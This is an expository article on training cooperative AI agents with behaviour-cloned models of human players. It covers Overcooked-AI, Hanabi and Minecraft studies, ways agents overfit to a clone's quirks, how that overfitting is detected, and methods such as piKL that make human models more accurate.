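| Kitchen | Bonuses end | Shift to the clone begins | Only the clone from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 6 | 1 | 7 |
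| Coordination Ring | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Forced Coordination | 4 | – | 0 |
| Counter Circuit | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Training on Forced Coordination needed no self-play. Neither chef can deliver a soup alone in this layout, so the agent gets no reward unless it learns its part of the job, whoever its partner is.

In the other four kitchens, the bonuses have ended by the time the agent plays only with the clone, so the last phase of training rewards only delivered soups. This order doesn't seem to be essential. Knott and colleagues used the same method in four new kitchens, where they began the shift from self-play to the clone at 3 million steps and completed it at between 7 and 13 million, depending on the kitchen, but kept the bonuses until 20 million. They found these values by trial and error, so the schedule will probably need tuning again in a new environment.

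Carroll and colleagues report that reinforcement learning worked poorly from one of the two starting positions in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, and the agent left most of the hard work to the clone. From the other position, the clone-trained agent and the human proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that the human's role in that kitchen is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

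An agent that starts with a self-play phase may learn only part of the task in that phase. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) describes self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages that had learned to put onions in the pot but not to deliver the soup. In Cramped Room, self-play agents had learned to collect soup with a plate but not to carry onions to the pot. Two copies can split the work this way and still score well together. An agent that starts from such a policy has to learn the rest of the task with the clone, which may already be doing that part.

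### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues tested each agent by pairing it with the human proxy, which no agent in the main comparison had trained with. They averaged the reward over 100 games of 400 steps and repeated the training with five random seeds. They also swapped the starting positions, which mattered most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two players have different jobs.

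Carroll and colleagues compared the clone-trained agent with a self-play agent, the clone itself used as the agent, and an agent from population-based training. In the last method, three agents trained in pairs, with one agent in each pair held fixed while the other learned. After each round, a copy of a better agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst one. They expected that this variety might make the agents more robust to new partners, but three agents that learn together can easily end up playing alike.

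Carroll and colleagues published the scores only as bar charts and described the differences in words. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their usual partners but far worse with the proxy. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy than either of them, and the clone's own score tended to fall in between. A planning agent that relied on the clone did badly because it got stuck. In their user study, the clone-trained agent was also the best overall with real people, though by a smaller margin.

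Comparing the clone-trained agent with the clone is useful, although another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the comparison was appropriate because the goal is to work with a person, not to act like one. Both agents depend on the same recordings, so the difference between their scores shows roughly how much an agent gains by learning to respond to human play instead of copying it.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a reference agent directly with the proxy, using the same algorithm and settings as for the clone-trained agent. Let π_P be the proxy, π_ref the reference agent and π_BC the clone-trained agent. The gap between them is

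J(π_P, π_ref) − J(π_P, π_BC).

Both agents play with the same partner in the test and differ only in their training partners, so Carroll and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the clone's inaccuracy as a model of the proxy. The clone-trained agent fell short of the reference but came closer to it than the self-play agent did.

The reference agent's score also helps explain why self-play agents do so badly with the proxy. Part of their drop in score is unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker cook than another self-play agent, and even the reference agent scores less with the proxy than a self-play pair does. But a self-play agent paired with the proxy scores far below the reference agent, so most of the remaining loss must come from how the self-play agent plays with the proxy.

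The gap doesn't measure how far the clone is from real people, who probably differ from it more than the proxy does. The reference is not an upper limit, since reinforcement learning may fail to find the best response, as seems to have happened in Asymmetric Advantages. The five seeds cover only randomness in the agent's training, so the error bars don't show how much the result depends on the hand-picked clone and proxy.

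Strouse and colleagues repeated the experiment with new recordings, their own version of the game and a different learning algorithm. Their clone-trained agent also scored significantly higher than a self-play agent when each was paired with a held-out clone. The 2019 result is therefore unlikely to have come from a detail of the original code.

However, they got even better scores with fictitious co-play, a method that uses no human data in training. It first trains 32 self-play agents separately and saves each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learns to play with all 96 saved partners, which range from random to expert. Paired with the held-out clone, this agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups in 540 steps. The average fell to 4.7 when they left out the partly trained partners.

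The clone-trained agent thus scored lower than an agent that had never trained with a clone, even when the test partner was a clone. Practice with unskilled partners clearly helps a lot, so some of the clone's advantage over a self-play partner may come simply from its mediocre play. One way to test this is to train an agent with a single, partly trained self-play partner that scores about as well as the clone.

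Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, provide more direct evidence that expecting too skilled a partner lowers reward. Their agent, Albatross, takes an estimate of its partner's skill as an input. They paired it with a clone in Counter Circuit and fixed this estimate at different values. Small errors made little difference, but greatly overestimating the clone's skill significantly reduced reward. The network was the same each time, so the drop must come from the wrong estimate.

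Scores with a clone are an imperfect way to compare agents. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by clones with Carroll and colleagues' recordings in three kitchens and found that the clones' games did not cover the full range of human play. An agent could therefore score well with a clone and still fail with people who play in ways the clone never does. Clones can also be fitted to very little data. Zhang and colleagues used five games per kitchen, except in Forced Coordination, where they used only three.

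Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers fit their clones differently. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) removed all steps in which both players stood still and gave rare actions more weight, which they found improved performance. They then used the better of two models as the proxy. A more active proxy will probably deliver more soups with almost any agent.

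### What the agent learned to do

Carroll and colleagues also described differences they saw in how the agents played, though they call these observations speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. When a person filled the bottom pot, the self-play agent waited by the top one for its partner to deliver a soup from it. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

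In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would move in one direction during each part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the two often collided and kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent could both lead and follow. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to fetch a soup, even if a person was in the way, but tended to adapt its route to the person's when carrying onions.

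This is the behavior one would expect from a best response to a varied partner. If the clone sometimes uses the bottom pot, an agent that ignores that pot loses reward in training. In self-play, once both copies of the agent have settled on the top pot, they have no incentive to pay attention to the bottom one.

Without memory, the agent can respond to where its partner is standing and what they are holding, but it can't learn during a game that this person prefers to go clockwise. Real people also gradually learn what an agent tends to do and adjust to it. The agent can't learn to make use of this, because the frozen clone follows the same policy throughout training.

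## How agents exploit the clone, and the tests that reveal it

During training, an agent tries many ways of playing and keeps those that score highest with the clone. Some of these would also work with people, but others score well only because the clone reacts differently from a person. An agent that learns the second kind is exploiting the clone. Both kinds raise the training score just as much, so training doesn't favor behavior that would work with people.

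Carroll and colleagues expected this problem in 2019, writing that human models made by imitation are prone to a distribution shift "that reinforcement learning will exploit". *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which also uses Overcooked-AI, describes how an agent that seeks the best response to a clone gains by exploring situations that differ from those in games between people, because it can exploit the clone's biases there.

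### A doorway example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent and its partner both need to use a narrow doorway. If the agent shares it, they earn 15, whoever the partner is. If the agent blocks it and keeps working, they earn 20 when the partner yields and 5 when the partner doesn't. With a partner who yields with probability p, blocking is worth

20p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 15p.

The clone yields 90% of the time, so blocking is worth 18.5 in training and the agent learns to block. Real people yield only 30% of the time, so with them blocking is worth 9.5, compared with 15 for sharing. Developers can't detect this problem from the training score, because it is higher than an agent that shares would have reached.

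Blocking beats sharing whenever p is above 2/3. A clone that yielded 60% of the time would still yield twice as often as people do, but it would do no harm, because blocking would be worth only 14 and the agent would share. The harm depends on whether the clone's error changes which policy looks best. Cross entropy is a poor guide to that because it counts every recorded step equally.

Real agents choose among far more than two policies. Suppose that ten policies would each earn 15 with people, and that the clone's errors shift each policy's training return by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. On average, the policy that looks best will appear to earn about 18.1, or about 21.5 if there are a thousand policies. Although the errors average zero, choosing the policy with the highest training return favors policies whose returns the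 errors inflate.

### How large the loss can be

Let π* be the agent policy that earns the most with real people, π_H, and let π_BC be the one that earns the most with the clone, π̂_H. The loss from training with the clone is J(π_H, π*) − J(π_H, π_BC). Adding and subtracting what the two policies earn with the clone gives

loss = [J(π_H, π*) − J(π̂_H, π*)] + [J(π̂_H, π_BC) − J(π_H, π_BC)] − [J(π̂_H, π_BC) − J(π̂_H, π*)].

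The last bracket can't be negative, because π_BC is the best response to the clone. The loss is therefore at most the sum of two estimation errors: how much training undervalues the best policy, and how much it overvalues the policy the agent chose. In the doorway example, training estimates the value of sharing correctly, overvalues blocking by 9 and rates blocking 3.5 above sharing, so the loss is 0 + 9 − 3.5 = 5.5. If reinforcement learning misses the best response, as when the agent left most of the work to the clone in Asymmetric Advantages, that shortfall must be added.

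To see how these errors depend on the length of a game, imagine the same agent policy π in two games, one with a person and one with the clone. Match the random choices in the two games as closely as possible. The games stay identical until the two partners act differently. At each step, the probability of this is at most ε(π), the clone's error in the situations that the person and the agent reach together. (For a single situation, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two partners' action probabilities. ε(π) is the highest average of this at any step.) If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, a split at step t can change only the T − t + 1 rewards from that step on. Summing over all T steps gives

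|J(π_H, π) − J(π̂_H, π)| ≤ ε(π) × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε(π) T(T + 1)/2,

and so

loss ≤ [ε(π*) + ε(π_BC)] T(T + 1)/2.

Both limits grow in proportion to the clone's error per step and, as with compounding error, roughly with the square of the game's length. For a game of 400 steps, T(T + 1)/2 is 80,200, so each limit exceeds 400, the most the players could earn, once the clone and the person differ in more than about one move in 200. A clone of a person is very unlikely to be that accurate, so the limits guarantee nothing about any particular agent. They are useful mainly for showing where the clone has to be accurate.

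The clone has to be accurate in the situations that a person and the finished agent reach together. Researchers usually measure its error on held-out moves from games between two people, which may be a poor guide to its error once the agent steers the game into other situations. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives a related bound for agents that train in a learned simulator. The bound multiplies the simulator's error on its data by factors for how poorly the data cover the chosen policy and the policy it is compared with. The factor for the chosen policy can be arbitrarily large if that policy reaches situations absent from the data. According to the paper, such cases are likely in practice, because a simulator with little data about a region may make it look much better than it is, which leads training to favor policies that go there.

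In the doorway example, suppose that standoffs take up one recorded step in 1,000 and that the clone acts wrongly in half of them. These mistakes add only 0.0005 to its average error on the recordings, too little to notice. If the agent causes standoffs that take up one step in ten, the mistakes add 0.05 to the clone's average error when it is paired with that agent.

Carroll and colleagues' clone was decent at predicting people who were playing with AI agents, but the published figures average over games with three types of agent, two of which had never trained with a clone. These averages don't show how well the clone predicted people who played with the agent that had trained with the clone.

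Cross entropy also doesn't give ε directly. It is the sum of people's own unpredictability and a divergence D between their behavior and the clone's, so a value like the 1.89 in Minecraft could come mostly from either one. The clone's average error is at most √(D/2), so even if D were only 0.02, the error could be as high as 0.1.

### Quirks that the agent relies on

Three faults can make a clone a misleading partner, and the evidence for them varies in quality. One is that the clone has quirks that the agent comes to rely on.

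Carroll and colleagues saw a drastic case with a planning agent that used A*, a standard search algorithm, to look through future states of the kitchen. The agent used the clone to predict its partner's next move. Randomness would have made the search require too much computation, so the researchers had every player always make its most probable move. When this planner played with the human proxy instead of the clone, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, and the pair earned little or nothing. A planner that used the proxy as its model did well with the proxy. The two planners differed only in their human model, so the first one's plans must have depended on details of the clone that the proxy didn't share.

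The deterministic play probably made the failure much worse. If the planner tries to enter a tile because the clone would leave it, but the proxy stays put, nothing in the kitchen changes and both players repeat the same choices until the game ends. A little randomness in either player would eventually break the loop. A planner that treats every predicted move as certain also depends more on the clone than a PPO agent does, because the PPO agent trains with a clone that varies its moves. Carroll and colleagues ran the test in only two kitchens, in games of 100 steps. For these reasons, the test is direct evidence that a plan can depend on one clone's quirks, but a poor measure of how much reward a clone-trained agent loses as a result.

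Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, fitted a clone to a much larger dataset, 235,000 online games of the card game Hanabi, and trained an agent as a best response to that clone. In Hanabi, two players see each other's cards but not their own, and they exchange a limited number of hints to play the cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistaken plays gets 0.

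| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| People in the recorded games | 15.88 |
| Clone with a copy of itself | 19.72 |
| Clone-trained agent with the clone | 23.19 |
| Clone-trained agent with experts, 111 games | 21.21 |
| Clone-trained agent with 56 people of mixed skill | 16.73 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that the clone-trained agent overfitted to the clone's imperfections, because its score of 23.19 with the clone was about as high as another agent's score with a much stronger partner. That partner was a second human model they had built, which scored about 22 with itself, and the agent trained with it scored 23.0 to 23.3 with it. An agent may, for example, find an unusual action that happens to make its neural partner play slightly better but doesn't have that effect on people. The clone's reaction to a new convention is also not well defined, because nobody in the recordings used that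 convention. People who meet such a convention may get confused, or even quit because they think their partner makes no sense.

The scores with people are consistent with this, but the drop from 23.19 to 16.73 doesn't measure exploitation, because any agent would lose points with partners less steady than the clone. The clone always made its most probable move, which removes much of the carelessness of real play, and it scored higher with itself than people did in the recordings. Human experts averaged only 14.54 with the same 56 people. The experts who played the 111 games had several games to get used to the agent, which probably raised its score.

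### Situations the recordings never covered

A clone may also act badly because the recordings contain nothing similar to the current situation. Knott and colleagues tested this by putting clones into unusual kitchen situations in which the right response is obvious, such as when somebody has left a finished soup on a counter. The best clone for each kitchen responded correctly only 21% of the time, compared with 81% for a rule-based human model that lists the open tasks and picks one. In full games with a range of partners, the two differed much less, with average scores of 71.8 and 77.7. An agent that trains with such a clone therefore practises with a partner that plays almost normally most of the time but usually fails when something unusual happens.

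A clone may fail to reproduce behavior that is in the recordings. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares recorded people with clones by the share of the onions that a given player put in the pot and the share of the soups that this player delivered. Both shares varied widely among the recorded people, but the clones' games covered only a narrow part of that range.

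One possible reason is that a clone without memory averages over people. Suppose half of all players place 20% of the onions and the other half place 80%. A clone that has an even chance of fetching each onion will place about half of them. In a game with 24 onions, it would place at most 20% or at least 80% of them only about once in 650 games. The agent would then almost never practise with a partner who specializes, although every player in the recordings specialized.

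The comparison shows fairly directly that the clones' play is too narrow, at least on these two ratios. It doesn't show that any agent exploited that narrowness, or how much reward an agent lost because of it.

### Human abilities the clone lacks

People adapt to the agent as they play. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' study always delivered a soup by going right and then down, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking the way. Going down first would have taken only one more action. People could learn the agents' route during the game and stay clear of the corner, but a frozen clone can't learn during a game.

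Carroll and colleagues note that the clone-trained agent can't learn to use this ability. That follows from how the method works, so it hardly needs an experiment, but they didn't measure how much this hurts performance. In terms of the bound, the clone's lack of this ability mainly makes training undervalue good policies. Suppose that passing onions over a counter confuses people for half a minute and saves time from then on. With a partner that never learns to adjust, passing would look like a bad idea throughout training, and the agent would stop doing it.

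Human adaptation can also hide exploitation. In the doorway example, people who find that the agent never moves may start to yield more often. If they yielded more than two thirds of the time, blocking would earn more than sharing, but only because the people had done all the adjusting. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that people can also make up for a poor partner by doing the task themselves, which narrows the score gap between good and bad agents. They therefore asked participants to rate the agents as well.

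### Scores with a held-out proxy

The easiest test for exploitation is to pair the agent with the human proxy. If the agent scores much worse with the proxy than with its own clone, it has learned something that works only with that clone. The test can't detect errors that the clone and the proxy share.

Let h be the probability that a real person yields at the doorway. Suppose the clone yields with probability h + b + c and the proxy with probability h + b + d, where b is an error they share and c and d are their separate errors. Comparing their yield rates reveals only c − d, however large b is. If h is 0.3, b is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0, the clone yields 90% of the time and the proxy 80%. An agent that blocks then earns 17 with the proxy, which is close to the 18.5 it earned in training and more than the 15 earned by an agent that shares. With people, the agent that blocks would earn only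 9.5, while the agent that shares would earn 15.

The clone and the proxy probably share errors, since they have the same design and the same kind of data. The test therefore favors a clone-trained agent over a self-play agent, because only the clone-trained agent has had millions of steps to learn to exploit these errors.

Liang and colleagues left clone-trained agents out of their comparison using a proxy because, they argue, such agents can "easily exploit this metric." They evaluated those agents only in games with 80 real people and don't report how large the advantage with the proxy would have been. In the 2019 study, the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy, as one would expect if the proxy inflated its scores. Carroll and colleagues instead suggest that people adapt to the self-play agents and the proxy doesn't. Both explanations may be true, and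 their data can't distinguish between them.

The advantage doesn't always decide the ranking, as the higher score of Strouse and colleagues' fictitious co-play agent showed.

### Unfamiliar partners

Another test pairs the agent with partners that behave quite unlike the ones it trained with, to find out what it has come to rely on. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* uses simple scripted partners. One keeps putting onions on the counters, another does the same with dishes, and others either only fill pots or split their time between filling pots and delivering soup.

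None of the agents in that comparison had trained with a clone, but their scores show how much a proxy can miss. One agent had trained with a varied population of self-play partners, and the other with a population in which half the partners also had random preferences, such as for handling onions. The table gives their scores in Counter Circuit. The first row is averaged over the two starting positions.

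| Partner | Agent trained with varied partners | Agent trained also with biased partners |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 110 | 107 |
| Script that puts onions on counters | 89 | 108 |
| Script that puts dishes on counters | 53 | 79 |

The two agents looked equally good when paired with the clone, but the one trained with biased partners did clearly better with the scripts. It also scored significantly higher when people played with the agents in this kitchen. In a new kitchen that offered both onions and tomatoes, the gap was very large. With a script that used only tomatoes, the agent trained with biased partners scored 278 and the other scored 20.

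However, the scripts aren't a neutral test. They are partners with strong preferences for certain objects or tasks, and the winning agent had trained with partners that varied in the same way, though not with the scripts themselves. Scripts can also only test for habits that someone has thought of.

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test of this kind outside games. They built eight models of highway drivers and six models of people handing over an object, and trained a separate agent with each. Then they paired every agent with a second set of models of the same types, fitted to other recordings. They also measured how closely each model's behavior resembled that of the recorded people, and checked whether the closest model was the best training partner.

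In driving, the model closest to people, by the average difference in features such as speed and distance to the car ahead, was a behavior-cloned network. It was also the best or nearly the best training partner, even though its crash rate was 63% and the rule-based drivers hardly ever crashed. In handovers, the model with the smallest average difference from people was the worst training partner of the six. None of the measures tested was reliable across both tasks and all settings.

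Jiang and colleagues also found that training with the same type of model used in the test wasn't always best. When the test partners followed a standard rule-based driving model, the agent trained with that model scored lower than agents trained with five of the other models. If reinforcement learning always found the best response to its training partner, this would rarely happen except because of small differences between the two fitted versions of the model. The partner must therefore affect both what the agent learns and how well it learns. Jiang and colleagues suggest that cars that drive badly may provide useful practice in difficult situations, though cars that moved at random made poor partners.

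These results suggest that not every error in a clone harms the agent. But the agents were tested only with other models, never with real drivers or people handing over objects, so these tests would also have missed any error shared by all the models.

### Unit tests for unusual situations

Knott and colleagues adapted unit tests, which programmers use to check that a program gives the right output in specific cases, including rare ones, to evaluate Overcooked agents. They did this after finding in preliminary experiments that people's play varied too much to reveal anything without huge samples. They listed unusual situations, dropped those without a clearly correct behavior, and turned the rest into concrete starting positions. They then watched trained agents and played with them to find further weaknesses to test.

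| What is unusual | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State of the kitchen | A soup stands on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| | The agent holds the wrong object | Put it down |
| | The agent is in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| | There are unusually many objects on the counters | Carry on as normal |
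| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
| | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Partner, and the agent needs memory to notice | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

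Each situation has several slightly different versions, such as one with the agent in a different position, because a learned policy can succeed in one and fail in another. An agent's score is its share of successes over 50 attempts per test. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran their rule-based human model with its most capable settings. It passed 86% of the kitchen tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. Apart from a rule for getting unstuck, this model has no memory, so a good result on the memory tests doesn't prove that an agent remembers what its partner did.

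The main experiments used four new kitchens, with data from 28 to 31 games between people in each. They compared the test results with the usual measure, the average reward with held-out partners, using 20 partners (ten clones and ten versions of the rule-based model). No agent scored above 65% on the tests.

The tests and the average reward often gave different results. One variant of training started each game from a situation taken from the recordings instead of the standard starting position. For agents trained with clones, this raised the test scores but left the average reward about the same. Games with the held-out partners apparently seldom reach the situations where the extra practice would help. Some failures are also not due to the clones' errors, since changing only the starting positions improved the test scores.

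In another variant, the agent trained with ten clones and ten rule-based models. It did about as well on the tests as an agent trained with 20 clones, but scored higher with the held-out partners. Knott and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the held-out partners were the same mixture of clones and rule-based models. The whole gain came from one of the four kitchens. This is the same weakness of proxy scores, which make an agent look better when its test partners resemble its training partners.

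In the result most relevant to exploitation, Knott and colleagues trained agents with 20 clones, drawing one at random for each game. They fitted all 20 to the same recordings, so the clones differed only in their random seeds. These agents earned a higher average reward than agents trained with only the best of the 20, and they scored higher on all three types of test. The gain can't come from new information about people, because the extra clones added no human data.

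A likely explanation is that each clone has its own quirks, and an agent can't rely on one clone's quirks if it also has to play with the other 19. If one clone yields at the doorway 90% of the time but the 20 yield 60% of the time on average, blocking is worth only 14 and the agent learns to share. The group may also have helped by giving the agent practice with weaker partners, since the single clone was the best player of the 20, or because any variety makes an agent more robust. But when Knott and colleagues replaced a single rule-based model with a varied group, the results stayed the same or got worse, so variety alone isn't always enough. If all 20 clones yield about 90% of the time because they share the same features and recordings, the agent will still learn to block.

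## Bringing the human model closer to people before training

Training with several clones doesn't remove the errors they share, so researchers also need a more accurate model of people. Clones fitted to few recordings tend to be less competent than the people they copy, and two of the methods below use the task's reward to improve them. Other researchers propose collecting more useful recordings, learning without a clone, or building human-like partners in a different way. Researchers have tested only some of these methods with real people.

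### piKL: a clone that looks ahead

A clone picks moves that resemble the recordings without working out their consequences, which matters most in games that require planning. The chess program Maia is a set of clones, each fitted to about 10 million online games between players of similar skill. The version fitted to players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games, where people also have little time to plan.

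Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed to fix this by adding search to the clone. Let τ be the clone's policy and Q(a) the expected future reward after action a. Their method, piKL, looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), summed over all actions a.

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if π equals the clone's policy and grows as the two move apart. The constant λ sets how much reward a given departure from the clone must bring. The solution is

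π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

so piKL multiplies each of the clone's probabilities by a factor that grows with the action's value. The table shows the effect on a builder who can place a correct block, wait or place a wrong block. The clone's probabilities are invented.

| Action | Q | Clone alone | λ = 4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a correct block | 1 | 30% | 36% | 56% | 96% |
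| Wait | 0 | 60% | 56% | 41% | 4% |
| Place a wrong block | −1 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.01% |

If the clone assigns an action zero probability, that probability stays at zero however much reward the action would bring. This keeps the model from developing conventions that no person uses.

In practice Q is unknown, and piKL estimates it with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. In each position, the search next tries the action with the highest value of

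Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N(a) counts how often it has tried a there and N is the total over all actions. The second term is large for actions that the clone considers likely and the search has rarely tried. The search therefore starts with the moves a person would probably make and returns to those that turn out well. The share of visits each action receives becomes its probability.

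*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that these shares approximately maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from τ. For a fixed number of simulations, a larger search constant c means a larger penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence with π and τ swapped, which gives a slightly different solution, π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with λ = 1, the probabilities become 57%, 39% and 4%, almost the same as before. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical.

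With only 50 simulations per move, the search raised the share of moves Maia predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900 to 1999, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100 to 1199. We would expect this difference if stronger players plan further ahead. Some search settings won more than 90% of games against the clone without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. In Diplomacy, piKL scored 1.4 times as much as the clone and predicted human moves about as accurately. None of these games had a human opponent.

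### Tuning piKL in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues ran this search on top of the clone they had fitted to all 18 episodes. A search visits only a few of Minecraft's 20,000 actions and gives the rest a probability of zero, so a single human action outside that set would make the cross entropy of its predictions infinite. To avoid this, they used the formula with α, which gives a positive probability to every action that has one under the clone.

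They then compared three values of the search constant c.

| Human model | Cross entropy, people alone | Cross entropy, people with a helper | House complete after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, c = 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 21% | 36% | 65% | 88% |
| piKL, c = 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
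| piKL, c = 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 39% | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30 because it combines a fairly low cross entropy with a building rate close to people's. The model with c = 10 is closer to people at ten minutes but builds much too fast at the start. The gaps between the model's progress and people's at the four times add up to 12 percentage points with c = 30, compared with 37 for c = 10 and 32 for c = 50. Prediction worsens only slightly with c = 30. The probability the model typically gives a person's next action falls from 15% to 14%, while progress after ten minutes rises from 41% to 75%. The human rates probably come from the nine recorded solo episodes, though, so part of the close match may be luck.

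The human model is still limited because its search plans as if the helper did nothing. The clone inside the model reacts to the helper, since its input shows which blocks the helper has changed, but the search leaves all the remaining work to the builder. A person who sees the helper digging out the foundation may leave it and start on the walls, whereas the search still predicts reward for digging there.

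The cross entropies fit this explanation. The clone's cross entropy is 0.10 higher for people with a helper than for people alone. This gap grows to 0.17, 0.22 and 0.33 as c falls and the search has more influence, though other faults in the search could also widen it. Either way, the model is least accurate for people who have help, and the assistant always plays the helper during training.

A search that did take the agent's behavior into account could introduce a different error. In the doorway example, the pair earns 20 if the partner yields to an agent that blocks the way and 5 if not. With λ = 5, piKL turns an accurate clone's 30% chance of yielding into

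0.3e⁴ / (0.3e⁴ + 0.7e) ≈ 90%,

which is high enough for the agent to learn to block. Because the reward is shared, adding search tends to make a human model more accommodating, including where real people are stubborn or don't see what the agent is doing. Matching people's overall score doesn't rule this out, so λ should also be checked against how people react to the agent.

### piKL with real people in Hanabi

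The Minecraft study with people included no assistant trained with a plain clone. Hu and colleagues made a direct comparison in Hanabi, where they used piKL to model players of different skill. They generated 250,000 games with piKL, varying λ from player to player, and trained a new network on those games with the approximate value of λ as an input. Playing with copies of itself, this model scored between 21.8 and 22.7, compared with 19.7 for the clone. Even its weakest setting scored far above the average of 15.9 for people in the recorded games, so it probably represents beginners poorly. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

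Hu and colleagues then trained an agent with this model. During training they favored actions to which the clone assigned high probability, and they let the finished agent search during play. The table compares this agent with the one they trained with the clone.

| Human partners | Clone-trained agent | Agent trained with piKL |
|---|---|---|
| 56 people of mixed skill, average score | 16.73 | 17.18 |
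| Experts, average score | 21.21 | 22.23 |
| Experts, games with the maximum score | 22.5% | 31.9% |

The difference between the two agents when playing with the 56 people is well within the margin of error. For the experts, Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. Their standard errors imply that these are one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The results favor the new agent but don't establish that it is better. They also don't show how much the human model contributed, because the two agents also differ in how they were trained and whether they search during play. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three changes separately.

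### Starting the clone from a competent player

piKL begins with a clone and moves it toward rewarding play. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, go in the opposite direction. They first train a self-play agent in many different kitchens, then use its weights as the starting point for behavior cloning. Normally a clone starts from random weights and has to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people differ from a perfect cook. If it can already cook, the recordings are needed only for the differences. The method assumes that people act more like a near-optimal player than like a random one.

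This approach also requires a simulator, a reward function and enough computing power to train the first agent, but it may make hand-designed features unnecessary. The clones in this study received the full kitchen grid and had to play in kitchens they had never seen.

For the test, Yang and colleagues replaced the human with a simulated "true" person, a program with some settings fitted to real play and others chosen by hand. They recorded it playing with a copy of itself for one game in each of 40 kitchens and fitted the clones to half of the games. They then scored the clones in five kitchens ranging from the easiest to the hardest.

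The ordinary clone delivered no soups in any of the five. The clones that started from the self-play agent did deliver soups, and scored much closer to the simulated person. Freezing all layers except the last, so that the recordings could change only how the network used what it had already learned, helped slightly.

The cross entropies barely differed, even though only one kind of clone could cook. About 55% of the simulated person's actions were waits, and the ordinary clone scored well mostly by giving waiting too much probability. A model that gave waiting a 55% probability regardless of the state of the kitchen, and split the rest evenly over the other five actions, would score about 1.41, well below the 1.79 of a uniform guess.

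Yang and colleagues also trained an agent with each clone and paired it with the simulated person. The agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent. The agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. So training with a bad enough clone can be worse than training without one, and a better starting point can reverse this.

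No real people took part, and the simulated person doesn't adapt to its partner. The ordinary clone is also a weak baseline because it never finishes a soup, whereas Carroll and colleagues' clones, which used hand-designed features, could cook in the kitchens they were fitted to. Where the recordings contain nothing relevant, the improved clone probably follows the self-play agent's habits, including arbitrary ones such as always going clockwise. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their clone as the policy that piKL stays close to.

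### Recording people with the current agent

Neither method adds information about how people react to the agent. The most direct way to get it is to refit the clone to games between people and the current agent, as Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2019. They didn't try this, and Laidlaw and colleagues fitted their human models to a single round of recordings, so neither study shows how much refitting would help.

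The doorway example shows why it might. At the rates assumed there, an hour of recordings would contain 18 standoff steps if two people played together, but 1,800 if a person played with an agent that blocks. The refitted clone would then have many examples of what people do in a standoff.

The old recordings have to stay in the data. Once the refitted clone stops yielding, the agent learns to share the doorway, so standoffs become rare again in the next round. A clone fitted only to that round could go back to yielding. People also adapt, so after many standoffs the recordings may show them giving way to this particular agent, and a clone without memory would copy that as a general habit.

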